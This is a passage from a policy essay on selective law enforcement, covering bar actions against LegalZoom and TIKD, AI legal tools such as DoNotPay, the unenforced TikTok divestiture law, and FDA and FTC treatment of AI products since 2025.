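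Of the 31 bodies that could say where their complaints came from, 13 received more than half from lawyers and eight received more than half from clients or consumers. Among respondents, 84 percent thought that unauthorised practice threatened the public and 78 percent thought that it threatened lawyers, but 69 percent could not recall a case of serious injury in the past year. Almost all of those who recalled one described immigration fraud, typically cases in which an undocumented immigrant had paid a large sum and received nothing.

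These are officials' own estimates, and immigrants who have been cheated may be afraid to complain, so the survey cannot show that serious harm was rare. Still, these offices exist to prevent harm, and one would expect officials to remember cases of it. Virginia's ethics counsel conceded that the bar had been unable to prove any harm from routine document preparation by nonlawyers. The Virginia bar nonetheless took the position that companies like LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, were breaking the law.

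Enforcers had become more attentive to customers. In Rhode's earlier survey, which covered 1979, only 2 percent of 1,188 matters began with a customer's complaint and involved a specific injury.

Few of these cases reached court. Of 32 bodies, 28 reported ten or fewer court proceedings a year, and many settled most cases informally, usually with a warning or a cease-and-desist letter. In New York, by contrast, only the attorney general and district attorneys could enforce the ban. A lawyer for the state bar association complained that prosecutors would never make it a high priority unless someone had suffered real harm. Rhode and Ricca think real harm is closer to the right test, and they favour moving enforcement to publicly accountable officials. They also say states with many immigrants would have to fund those officials properly, because officials who gave enforcement low priority could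 neglect real fraud.

### LegalZoom and the North Carolina bar

LegalZoom's customers answer an online questionnaire, and its software uses the answers to fill in a template for a will, articles of incorporation or another document. The North Carolina State Bar cleared the company to operate in 2003, according to the ABA Journal. Five years later, a committee of the bar decided that LegalZoom was breaking the law.

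In its *Letter of Caution* (2008), a North Carolina State Bar committee rejected LegalZoom's argument that it gave no legal advice and was like a scrivener, who writes down what someone else dictates. The committee reasoned that whoever picks the template and its clauses is giving legal advice. It found that LegalZoom had exercised legal judgment "even if that judgment is part of an automated software design system". It demanded proof within 15 days that the company had stopped, and warned of a court order and criminal charges.

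The committee's concern was reasonable, because a program that decides which clauses go into a will does part of a lawyer's job, and the customer may not know what it left out. But the committee cited no customer who had been harmed by a faulty document.

LegalZoom essentially ignored the letter, according to Bloomberg BNA's *LegalZoom Fought the North Carolina Bar and LegalZoom Won*, and the bar did not ask a court to stop it. But when LegalZoom wanted to offer a prepaid plan giving subscribers access to lawyers, the bar cited the letter in refusing to register the plan, according to the ABA Journal's *LegalZoom Sues North Carolina State Bar, Seeks to Register Legal Services Plan*. No court had yet ruled on the letter's accusation. LegalZoom sued in 2011 for a ruling that its documents were lawful, and the bar brought its own claim only after that.

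That case was still open when the Supreme Court decided *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* in February 2015. Practising dentists held six of the eight seats on the state's dental board. The board had sent dozens of cease-and-desist letters to non-dentists who charged less than dentists to whiten teeth, and many of them stopped. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as a trade group shutting out its competitors.

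State bodies are normally immune from federal antitrust law when they carry out state policy. The Court held, six to three, that a board controlled by active members of the trade it regulates has this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto them, and not compete in the market itself. Nobody had supervised the dentists' letters in this way.

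A committee of practising lawyers that writes to a software company is in much the same position. Cease-and-desist letters had cost a bar almost nothing to send, but now each one might be evidence in an antitrust suit, where a winning plaintiff can collect three times its losses. In June 2015 LegalZoom filed an antitrust suit for $10.5 million against the bar and against individual defendants personally. They settled four months later. The timing suggests that the antitrust risk persuaded the bar to settle, although the older case also gave both sides a reason to compromise.

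In the settlement, North Carolina Superior Court's *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. N.C. State Bar* (2015), the parties agreed that LegalZoom's website was not practising law as long as the company:

- let customers see the blank template or the finished document before paying;
- had a North Carolina lawyer review every template;
- told customers that the forms were no substitute for a lawyer;
- disclosed its legal name and address;
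- did not disclaim liability or limit damages;
- did not make customers bring disputes in another state.

The judge made no findings, and neither side admitted anything. LegalZoom permanently gave up its claims against the individual defendants personally but kept the right to sue the bar again. The agreement would last two years at most, and if the law had not changed by then, both sides could go back to their old arguments. In the court order, LegalZoom and the bar, the regulator that had accused it of a crime, also promised to use their "best efforts" to get a bill, HB 436, through the state legislature.

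### The antitrust agencies and the 2016 statute

In *North Carolina HB 436* (2016), the FTC and Department of Justice responded to a state senator who had asked for their opinion of the bill. They argued that the practice of law should cover only work that needs specialised legal skill and involves a client relationship of trust or reliance. The agencies advised the legislature not to restrict document software without credible evidence of harm, and to check whether any harm was materially worse than the harm customers suffer from lawyers. They said regulation should focus mainly on deceptive marketing, and objected that the bill covered only websites, since similar products sold in other forms raised the same issues.

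The North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act to Further Define the Term "Practice Law"* (2016), which the governor signed on 30 June, turned the six settlement conditions into general law, almost word for word. It added a seventh, which requires providers to run a complaints process and pass any concerns about unauthorised practice to the bar. Providers must also register, but the bar cannot refuse them, and the fee is at most $100 to start and $50 a year after that. Any website could now operate on the same terms as LegalZoom, whereas the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's letters to Upstart had covered only Upstart.

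Some of the legislature's choices favoured lawyers. It did not follow the agencies' suggestion to extend the exemption beyond websites, and it stated that no unlicensed website may prepare for someone else a contract or deed transferring land. It also let people harmed by unauthorised practice seek an injunction as well as damages.

### Missouri and Texas

In Missouri, LegalZoom faced enforcement by its customers, who can sue an unlicensed provider for three times what they paid. Todd Janson, who had bought a will for $121.95, sued in December 2009 on behalf of every Missouri customer since 2004. He and the other plaintiffs did not argue that any document was defective.

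Laughrey (2011), the judge in *Janson v. LegalZoom.com, Inc.*, had to choose between two lines of Missouri cases. One allowed companies to sell blank divorce forms with general instructions, and the other restricted businesses that prepared documents for customers. LegalZoom's questionnaire skipped questions based on earlier answers and sometimes showed customers how most people had answered. Its software deleted clauses it classified as irrelevant, and customers did not see the document until it arrived. Laughrey decided that this was closer to preparing documents than to selling blank forms. She wrote that using a computer program "does not change the essence of this transaction", in a passage reproduced in *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice* (2011) on Eric Goldman's blog. She made an exception for patent and trademark applications, where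 she ruled for LegalZoom.

She left the rest for a jury, and the parties settled eleven days before the trial. Under the settlement described in the *Plaintiffs' Suggestions in Support of Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement Agreement*, LegalZoom would make $6 million available for claims, from which the plaintiffs' lawyers would seek up to $1.8 million. Recent customers who filed claims could receive about 163 percent of what they had paid, although nobody had shown their documents to be faulty. LegalZoom also agreed to drop advertising lines such as "LegalZoom takes over," offer new customers a free consultation with a Missouri lawyer, show customers sample documents, and have Missouri lawyers review its templates. The last two terms reappeared in North Carolina four years later.

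Missouri's bar could have ignored LegalZoom indefinitely without protecting it from Janson.

Texas settled the question faster. Its unauthorised practice committee, which the state supreme court appoints, persuaded a federal judge in 1999 to ban sales of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing wills and contracts. The legislature quickly exempted such software if it carried a clear notice that it was no substitute for a lawyer's advice. In June the Fifth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999).

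As with Uber in Austin, an enforcer won and the state legislature then reversed the result. In the Texas software case, however, the legislature overrode a committee that answered to the courts rather than to voters, and any software company could easily add the warning the legislature required.

### Florida and a competitor's complaint

TIKD, a Florida startup, helped drivers fight traffic tickets. A driver uploaded a photo of the ticket and paid a percentage of its face value. TIKD paid a licensed lawyer a flat fee to handle the case, covered any fine and court costs, and refunded the driver if the case ended with points on the licence.

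The complaint that led to the case came from a competitor, The Ticket Clinic, a law firm that defends drivers. One of its lawyers reported TIKD to the Florida Bar in spring 2017. In the Florida Private Practice Lawyers' *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Brief* (2019), the firm and several other lawyers told the state supreme court that the firm "competes directly with TIKD" and that the ruling would affect its revenue. The complaint fits the pattern in Rhode and Ricca's survey, though the firm's financial interest does not make the complaint wrong.

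The bar took the case to the Florida Supreme Court in January 2018. The court's referee, a judge, recommended dismissing it because licensed lawyers did all the legal work and there was no evidence that TIKD put the public at risk. In October 2021 the court rejected her recommendation. Lawson (2021), in *The Florida Bar v. TIKD Services LLC*, reasoned that TIKD might miss deadlines or fail to pay fines, and that, unlike a law firm, it did not have to keep drivers' money in a trust account. The court also reasoned that TIKD's interest in profit could conflict with its customers' interests and that it lacked the training to supervise lawyers.

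The worry about customers' money is reasonable, since a driver could lose his licence if TIKD went bankrupt before paying his fine. But all four concerns were about possible harm. Lawson acknowledged that most customers got a "good deal", and that TIKD apparently did not routinely miss deadlines. He thought this was "of no consequence", because a ruling for TIKD would let any other nonlawyer company sell legal services without the court's oversight. The court suggested that people who wanted to use new technology should ask it to change the rules.

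TIKD was already defunct by then, according to *Florida High Court Rules Traffic Ticket App Is Practicing Law* (Bolado, 2021), so the injunction only stopped it from starting again.

The *Dental Examiners* ruling did not protect TIKD, although the Justice Department argued in a separate antitrust suit that the Florida Bar had no automatic immunity. The ruling limits boards that act on their own, but when a state's highest court decides who may practise law, antitrust law treats the decision as the state's. A cautious bar therefore has good reason to send fewer letters and take the cases it cares about to court. That gives companies a proper hearing, but a small company may not survive long enough to benefit from it.

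### AI legal tools

DoNotPay began as a chatbot for contesting parking tickets and later advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In January 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, dropped a plan to have its AI coach a defendant through an earpiece in traffic court. He said that state bar prosecutors had threatened him with jail.

The FTC brought the formal case, accusing DoNotPay in 2024 of never having tested whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer. Under an order that became final in early 2025, the company paid $193,000, had to notify past subscribers, and may not claim, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. The agencies had recommended this approach to North Carolina. It leaves the product on the market and punishes false claims about it. Somebody must also show that the claims were unsupported, which the ban on unauthorised practice does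 not require.

Colorado has gone furthest in promising restraint. The state's Access to Justice Commission asked the Colorado Supreme Court to consider revising its rules to account for new technology, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing unauthorized practice of law regulations to embrace technology*. In September 2025 the Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which enforces the rules for the court, adopted a "nonprosecution policy". The policy gives low priority to cases against developers of legal-help technology, and the ABA Journal called it the first of its kind. EDRM's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* reports that a subcommittee of one of the court's advisory committees drafted the policy and that it has an end date.

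The policy was still in place in September 2026, but it does not make the tools lawful. The Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel warned in *Understanding Practice of Law Issue* (2026) that some providers "could be engaged in the unauthorized practice of law" and said it weighs harm, or potential harm, to consumers before acting. Developers therefore have a published statement of enforcement priorities, but it has the usual weaknesses of such statements.

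Zachary Price's objection to class-wide promises, that a President could use them to suspend what Congress enacted, has less force here than it did for federal agencies. Colorado's supreme court both regulates legal practice and oversees the office that made the promise, so nobody is overriding a separate lawmaker. Other states may copy the idea. The *Non-Prosecution Policy Toolkit* (2026), from the Duke Center on Law & Tech and IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, offers guidance to regulators considering it.

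General chatbots are a harder case because they will draft a will or a court filing, but their makers do not sell them mainly as legal products. The reasoning in North Carolina's 2008 letter could easily cover them, since a chatbot selects every clause. At least one plaintiff has tried this argument, in a suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to EDRM, the suit alleges that OpenAI is not a lawyer and seeks damages for unauthorised practice. Like the Missouri case, this is a claim for damages, which a bar's non-prosecution policy would not stop.

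### Asking for permission first

Upsolve, a nonprofit known for its free bankruptcy software, wanted to train volunteers such as clergy to advise people whom debt collectors had sued. Engstrom and Knowlton cite places where 90 to 95 percent of debt-collection defendants lose by default because they never respond. New York's prosecutors rarely enforced the state's ban on practicing law without a license, but Upsolve was unwilling to rely on that. In January 2022 it sued the state's attorney general, arguing that the First Amendment protected the volunteers' advice.

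That May, a federal judge agreed and barred her from prosecuting the programme. In September 2025 an appeals court set that order aside because the judge had applied too strict a constitutional test. It sent the case back, so Upsolve still had no final ruling after more than three years.

In August 2020, Utah's Supreme Court gave providers a way to get permission without a lawsuit. It opened a sandbox in which approved providers, including software companies and firms owned by nonlawyers, may sell legal services while an office monitors them for harm. The office's early reports counted a handful of harm complaints among tens of thousands of services. This is some of the best evidence that loosening the ban doesn't have to hurt many people, but complaints are a poor measure for products such as wills, whose defects usually go unnoticed until the buyer has died.

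### Prices, access and the firms that gave up

The prices in *Janson* suggest how much customers saved. They paid $121.95 for a will and $249 for a company's articles of organisation. At $300 an hour, the price of the will would buy less than half an hour of a lawyer's time. This comparison ignores quality and does not show whether lawyers cut their fees in response. The FTC and the Justice Department wrote only that document software "may" push lawyers' prices down.

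Researchers could test that by comparing how fees for wills and incorporations changed in Texas and North Carolina after those states exempted software with how they changed in states that did not. North Carolina's legislature promised to review its exemption by June 2018, but neither the settlement nor the statute required companies to report their prices or sales, which makes the comparison harder.

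A will or a set of articles does not help someone being sued by a landlord or debt collector, and the share of people in court without a lawyer has risen over recent decades. Engstrom and Knowlton reviewed nearly a century of research and concluded that specially trained nonlawyers can give high-quality help. That finding supports projects like Upsolve's, but it is less useful to regulators assessing software.

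Small companies probably bore most of the cost of uncertain enforcement. LegalZoom could afford $20,000 in costs in Washington State, a multimillion-dollar settlement in Missouri and four years in court in North Carolina. The conditions it accepted in North Carolina also suit large firms, because paying a local lawyer to review every template costs about the same for a hundred customers as for a hundred thousand.

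Startups that close after one letter leave almost no public trace, so it is hard to estimate how many there are. The best clue is Rhode and Ricca's survey of enforcers, three-quarters of whom believed that they had stopped the conduct in at least three-quarters of their cases, nearly always without a judge. LegalZoom was an exception because it ignored its letter and ended up helping to write the law.

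## The TikTok law, a clear statute left unenforced

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Congress passed in April 2024, names both TikTok and ByteDance. Officials therefore could not say they were unsure whether it applied, as they could with ride-hailing, crypto and online legal forms, where the laws had been written without them in mind. The Supreme Court upheld the act without dissent on 17 January 2025. Three days later President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and ByteDance kept control of TikTok's American business for another year.

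### What Congress required

The Act, Division H of *Public Law 118-50* (2024), applies to the companies that TikTok depends on, not to individual users. From 19 January 2025 it barred app stores from carrying TikTok and hosting companies from storing its software and data, unless ByteDance sold the app. Lawmakers feared that China could use the app to spy on or influence Americans, according to Michigan Public (2025). TikTok argued that the ban violated free speech and lost in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

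The President could postpone the ban once, by up to 90 days. To do so, he had to certify to Congress that there was a path to a sale, evidence of significant progress towards it, and binding legal agreements to carry it out.

The sale had to end Chinese control, which the Act defines to include a Chinese stake of 20 percent or more. It also had to rule out any "operational relationship" between the American business and ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that chooses videos. Congress let the President decide, after consulting other agencies, whether a sale met both requirements.

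Congress gave the Attorney General less freedom. She "shall" investigate potential violations and, if she finds one, "shall" pursue penalties.

### Five delays

TikTok shut itself off for American users late on 18 January. Apple and Google removed it from their stores, and its infrastructure providers Oracle and Akamai cut off service. The next day Trump, who was not yet president, promised to protect companies that brought it back. Oracle and Akamai restored service within hours, according to *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement* (Rozenshtein 2025). Apple and Google waited until February.

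Trump then signed five orders that stopped enforcement.

| Order signed | No enforcement until | State of the sale |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 | No sale under way |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 | No agreement signed |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 | No agreement signed |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | US and China had announced an outline |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 | Trump approved the plan for a joint venture |

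The Act allowed none of these delays. Trump did not use its extension clause, and in January he could not truthfully have certified that a sale was in progress. The clause also works by postponing the start of the ban, which had already begun when he took office. TikTok did not commit to a sale until December 2025, eleven months into the ban. Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, argues that even a false certification would probably have protected the companies better than an order not to enforce the Act.

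Congress itself could have moved the date. Senator Ed Markey, who wanted TikTok to stay online, introduced a bill to do so in January 2025, but it did not pass. According to a March letter to Trump published by Senator Markey's office (2025), Trump's order was unlawful and the tactic might work less well over time.

The sale closed on 22 January 2026, one day before the last delay ran out. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15 percent of the new company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech executives sue Trump and Bondi over TikTok deal*. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's limit, as CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* reports.

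The small stake is relevant only to the first test, but supporters treated it as proof that the sale complied. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, for example, describes the venture as free of foreign control on that basis. Critics say that ByteDance still owns the algorithm, which would be hard to reconcile with the second test. In July 2026 government lawyers concluded that a separate ban on TikTok on government devices no longer covered the app, a reading that Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) ridiculed.

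Companies that carry TikTok today face much less legal risk than they did in 2025, because the Act lets the President judge whether a sale qualifies. A qualifying sale ends the ban from then on, but nothing in the Act forgives earlier violations. For about a year of past conduct, the companies have only the government's promises to rely on.

### What the letters promised

In his first order, *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told the Attorney General to tell each provider in writing that it had not violated the Act and was not liable. The Justice Department sent Apple and Google letters on 30 January promising not to act. Apple wrote back on 8 February and Google on 10 February. On 11 February, Bondi sent both companies the letters in which she gave up the government's claims. Jacobin's *Big Tech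 Quietly Demanded Immunity for Working With TikTok* (2026) later reported that the companies had privately asked for such assurances.

When the second delay began, Bondi wrote to the companies again on 5 April. She wrote that, after a review of "the facts and circumstances", each company had committed no violation in a period that ran to 19 June, which meant she was clearing 75 days of conduct in advance. She repeated the promise to give up claims in her letters to Apple and Google, but not in those to Akamai, Amazon and Microsoft.

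Neither the department nor the companies published the letters. The public knew from press reports in February that they existed, but not what legal theory Bondi was relying on. People then requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, including in a request posted on the records-request site MuckRock, and the department released them in July 2025. The *New York Times* received a set, according to the ABA Journal's *AG Bondi cited this justification for Trump's power to ignore TikTok ban*. *Justice Department Releases Letters Concerning PAFACAA Enforcement* (Rozenshtein, 2025) lists ten recipients, including Oracle, T-Mobile and LG.

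### Five billion dollars for a million users

The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result of the violation. For a store that let one million people download TikTok, that comes to

1,000,000 × $5,000 = $5 billion.

A hosting company faces larger potential penalties than an app store because everyone who opens the app may count. With 170 million users, the maximum is $850 billion. An app store's potential penalties grow more slowly, since most users already had TikTok on their phones and count only when they download or update it. Yet the hosting companies resumed service first, even though at least some of them got the weaker letters.

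If there is a 1 percent chance that a later administration sues and wins the maximum penalty, the expected cost is $50 million for the store with a million downloads and $8.5 billion for a company hosting the whole service. That is probably far more than anyone earns from hosting one app for a year. A promise not to enforce the law was worth something only if it brought that chance very close to zero.

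The risk will last beyond Trump's term because the usual five-year limit lets the government sue until February 2030 over conduct in February 2025. However, the statute sets only a maximum penalty, so a judge who thought the letters did not bar a lawsuit could still rely on them to impose a small one.

### The case for waiting

In his first order, Trump justified the delay by noting that the ban had begun one day before he took office, leaving him no time to review the intelligence on TikTok or negotiate a way to avoid an abrupt shutdown. A new president's wish for a few weeks to study such a decision is understandable, but that argument was much weaker by September.

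Supporters can also say that delay let Trump keep the threat of a shutdown as a bargaining tool. China's government could block a sale of the algorithm, and he was negotiating tariffs with it at the same time. But Congress had designed the deadline to put pressure on ByteDance, and each delay gave ByteDance reason to expect another. The negotiations did produce a sale. Nobody can know whether a firm deadline would have produced a sale that cut more of the ties to ByteDance, or no sale at all.

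Bondi argued that Trump had found an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his constitutional duties in national security and foreign policy, so the Act was "properly read" not to intrude on those powers. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, answers that the Constitution also gives Congress power over foreign commerce. The leading modern case in which a president's foreign-affairs power prevailed over a statute, *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), concerned how passports describe Jerusalem, and the Court confined its ruling to the power to recognise foreign states. Rozenshtein adds that courts read a statute narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem only when its text is ambiguous.

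Rozenshtein's argument is stronger. The Supreme Court had considered only the free-speech challenge, so Bondi could have argued that the Act unconstitutionally limits the President, but she claimed to be interpreting it instead. If the President may set the ban aside whenever it interferes with diplomacy, it is hard to see why Congress allowed only one 90-day extension and attached three conditions to it.

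Congress passed the Act to reduce a security risk spread across the whole population, and violations of such a law rarely have an identifiable victim. That weakens the simpler defence of non-enforcement, which is that it hurt nobody in particular because users kept an app they liked and the companies kept a customer. The same defence would excuse ignoring most national security laws.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said the Act gives the president "an extraordinary amount of power", according to MPR News' *Trump signs executive order to pause TikTok ban* (2025). That is true of the decision whether a sale qualifies, but such power is harder to find in the clauses on extensions and investigations.

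### Can a president promise immunity?

Trump's orders come close to what Zachary Price argues a president may not do, because they covered every company and every kind of breach in advance. The likely defendants were around ten large companies that carried the app openly, so investigating them would have taken little time, and officials could not easily rely on the usual excuse that they can't pursue everyone.

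Giving up past and future claims goes further than declining to sue. Bondi based this step on the Attorney General's control of federal litigation and her power to settle, although there was no case to settle. Parties to a settlement normally give something in return, but neither Apple nor Google is known to have done so.

If the promise holds, a president could suspend a statute that only the Attorney General enforces and protect everyone who broke it from penalties even after he leaves office. A pardon can do something similar for crimes, but it cannot cover future crimes, and these penalties are civil. Rozenshtein expects that the promise would not bind a future administration, but no court has decided the question.

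The companies' second defence would be entrapment by estoppel, a narrow exception for people whom an official assured that their conduct was lawful. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959) the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer questions after officials wrongly led them to believe they had a right to refuse. In 1973 the Court applied similar reasoning to a company that had relied on an agency's longstanding reading of a pollution law.

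Rozenshtein doubted in January 2025 that this would help. The defendant's reliance must be reasonable, and the companies had shown that they understood the ban by obeying it. Trump had also written into his order that it created no enforceable rights. Bondi's later letters strengthen the defence because they contain no such disclaimer and she was the only official who could bring a case. But a company would still have to persuade a judge that its lawyers had read the Act and honestly believed her.

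### Why almost nobody could sue

In other fields, when officials chose not to enforce the law, someone else could often sue. A taxi cooperative took Uber to court in Germany, and Oregon sued Coinbase after the SEC dropped its case. Only federal officials can enforce the TikTok law, and in his first order on it, Trump called any attempt by states or private parties to do so an encroachment on the executive.

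The alternative was to sue the government. The Act requires any such challenge to be filed in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 90 days. A challenger to non-enforcement must also overcome *Heckler* and *United States v. Texas*. The word "shall" in the Act helps with *Heckler*, but the states lost *Texas* despite similar wording about arrests.

The parties with the clearest stake in the law had little reason to challenge the orders. Some experts expected Apple or Google to ask a court whether they could rely on Trump's order, but the companies turned to the Justice Department instead. Rivals such as Meta could perhaps have shown that TikTok's survival cost them money, but none sued. Google, which owns YouTube, was both a rival and one of the companies that needed the promise of non-enforcement.

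In June 2025 a shareholder sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, in Delaware for internal records on its compliance with the ban (Perera, 2025, *Alphabet Investor Sues Company For TikTok Docs*). Suing the company avoids having to establish standing to sue the government. Under Delaware law, directors may not knowingly make a company break the law, even when doing so is profitable, and a promise not to prosecute does not change that duty.

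The first direct challenge came on 5 March 2026, when two Californian software engineers who own shares in Alphabet and Meta petitioned the appeals court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, they argue that the delays and the sale were both unlawful, that ByteDance still controls the essential parts of TikTok, and that the deal lowered the value of their shares. They want the court to order the Attorney General to investigate. In April they added as a petitioner a former ByteDance employee, who says he lost his job because of the deal and that it reduced the value of his stock. They also alleged that Trump had turned down a lawful bid worth $6 billion more because the bidders, unlike the winners, had not given him money.

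In May, the government asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that shareholders cannot sue over harm to a company they own shares in, and that ByteDance, not the government, had dismissed the employee. It also argued that the petition was late, because the last action a court could review was Trump's order of 25 September 2025. That would put the deadline at 24 December, four weeks before the sale closed. The petitioners count from the closing, which would put them well within the limit.

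The employee's claim looks the most promising because he objects to Trump's approval of the sale, and the Act provides for review of decisions made under it. The claims about the delays are weaker because the last delay order was more than five months old when the petitioners filed. The court could therefore rule on the sale without deciding whether Trump was allowed to suspend the ban.

In July the court declined to rule on the government's motion separately and left it to the judges who will hear the whole case. They had not decided it by mid-November 2026, almost 22 months after the ban took effect.

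## US federal agencies and AI since 2025

In the TikTok case, the president suspended enforcement of a law that Congress had written with that app in mind. Congress has passed no general AI law, so federal agencies have mostly had to decide how far older laws on medical devices and deceptive business practices apply to AI. Since 2025 they have interpreted some of those laws narrowly. The White House and the Justice Department have also tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

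### Medical software that the FDA leaves alone

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has held back on regulating software since the 1980s. A 1976 law put the agency in charge of medical devices. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, even if it runs on an ordinary phone. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *AI and Health Care*, a paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, puts the cost at a few hundred thousand dollars for the most basic software. The review can take up to a year.

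The FDA spares some products this process by publishing guidance that describes a category of software and states that the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements against it. For example, the FDA does not make companies apply for symptom checkers, programs that list likely causes of an ailment the user describes. These programs remain devices under the law, and an injured patient can still sue.

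A statutory exemption is more durable than an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software from the definition of a medical device, including programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease. According to the Cato Institute, OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that can read users' health records, to fit that exemption.

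### Threats or rules

In *Agency Threats* (2011), the law professor Tim Wu gave the best-known defence of informal methods. He argued that an agency may do better to warn companies than to write rules or bring cases when an industry is changing fast. The facts about a new technology are unclear, so an early rule is likely to be wrong, and a warning is easy to revise. Wu thought such methods were much harder to justify in a settled industry. Brito (2014) replied that agencies often use informal methods to avoid the review that slows ordinary rulemaking. A company that gives in to a threat also never learns whether a court would have upheld it.

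Nathan Cortez, another law professor, was more worried about what happens after the early years, and his main example was the FDA. In 1987 the agency published a draft policy that exempted software if a competent person would check its output before it affected a patient. The FDA never finalized the policy and withdrew it only in 2005, after computing had changed radically. In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) argues that the agency's tentative first position became a weak default, and that regulators seldom revisit such defaults until a disaster forces them to.

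Cortez contrasts the FDA with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms. The FCC also began with informal warnings about how broadband companies should treat internet traffic, but it adopted binding rules in 2010. He concludes that agencies should use threats only as a short step towards binding action, and that those worried about acting too early can experiment with the timing of rules.

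The FCC's later history complicates the comparison. A court struck down most of the 2010 rules in 2014. The commission then adopted, repealed and readopted stronger ones as presidents changed, until an appeals court ended the cycle in January 2025. Although binding rules did not bring stability, they let opponents get a ruling on whether the FCC had the power to make them. Nobody could get such a ruling on the FDA's draft, because the agency never finished it.

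### The January 2026 guidance

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents. One covers software that advises doctors, some of which the Cures Act exempts from regulation as a device if the doctor can check the basis for the advice. The FDA had treated a program as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. It now says it will generally not enforce the device requirements where only one recommendation makes clinical sense. The other document covers wellness products, which may now use optical sensors to estimate blood pressure or blood oxygen if the maker sells them for wellness and not for diagnosis.

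In July 2025 the FDA warned WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, that it was selling an unauthorised medical device. The agency's approach soon changed, and Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* describes such low-risk products as "effectively fair game" under the new one. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that investors want predictability and that doctors should choose among competing products.

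The Cato Institute welcomed the FDA's changes but warned that changes made through guidance last only as long as the administration does, and that a reversal could cost investors billions. It wants the FDA to make formal rules instead.

Two Boston doctors thought the changes too modest. Their RealClearHealth article, *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, criticises the FDA for rejecting a petition for an easier route to market from Harrison.ai, an imaging company they have worked with. The company's chest X-ray program can report 124 findings abroad but only five in the United States. The article also cites a review in which 97 percent of AI devices for eye disease were available in the European Union and 8 percent in the United States. These figures are good evidence that the FDA is stricter, but they don't show that American patients are worse off, because a device can be on sale without working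 well. The January guidance did little for companies like Harrison.ai, since Congress kept software that analyses medical images inside the definition of a device.

The 1987 draft and the 2026 decision-support guidance both rely on a professional to catch the software's mistakes. That safeguard probably weakens as the software improves, because a doctor who has seen a program be right a thousand times has less reason to check its next answer.

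General chatbots mostly fall outside the FDA's rules because the rules depend on what a product's maker intends, and chatbot makers don't sell them as medical products. The Cato Institute argues that this test discourages developers from making chatbots better at health questions, since the FDA could treat the effort as proof of intent. It proposes that the agency promise not to enforce its rules against developers in exchange for performance data and reports of harm. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's similar agreement with Upstart never settled whether Upstart's product was lawful.

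### Why the FTC cancelled the Rytr order

The FTC can act against almost any business under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* describes "Operation AI Comply", a set of cases against five companies that the FTC announced in September 2024. One of the companies was Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could draft customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the tool gave subscribers the means to deceive shoppers, and that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and the final order in December 2024 banned it from offering any AI service for writing reviews or testimonials.

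In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December the FTC set aside the Rytr order, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The vote was 2–0. Both commissioners were Republicans, because Trump had dismissed the Democratic members in March.

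In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners go through three situations in which a supplier is liable for its customers' deception:

- it gives them deceptive marketing material;
- it sells something inherently deceptive;
- it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive.

They found that none applied. Rytr's tool had honest uses, such as writing a first draft for a customer to edit, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a fake review. The unfairness claim also failed, because it requires substantial injury to consumers and the complaint described none. They concluded that an order that corrected no violation could only burden the company.

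This argument is strong on the complaint as the FTC wrote it, because a ban on a product is a heavy remedy for harm that nobody had shown. It is weakest on what the company knew, since a company whose records show one subscriber producing thousands of reviews has some reason to ask what they are for. The commissioners also quoted the 2024 dissent of Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, who wrote that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and typewriters. Unlike a pencil or typewriter, however, the company's product invents the customer's experience.

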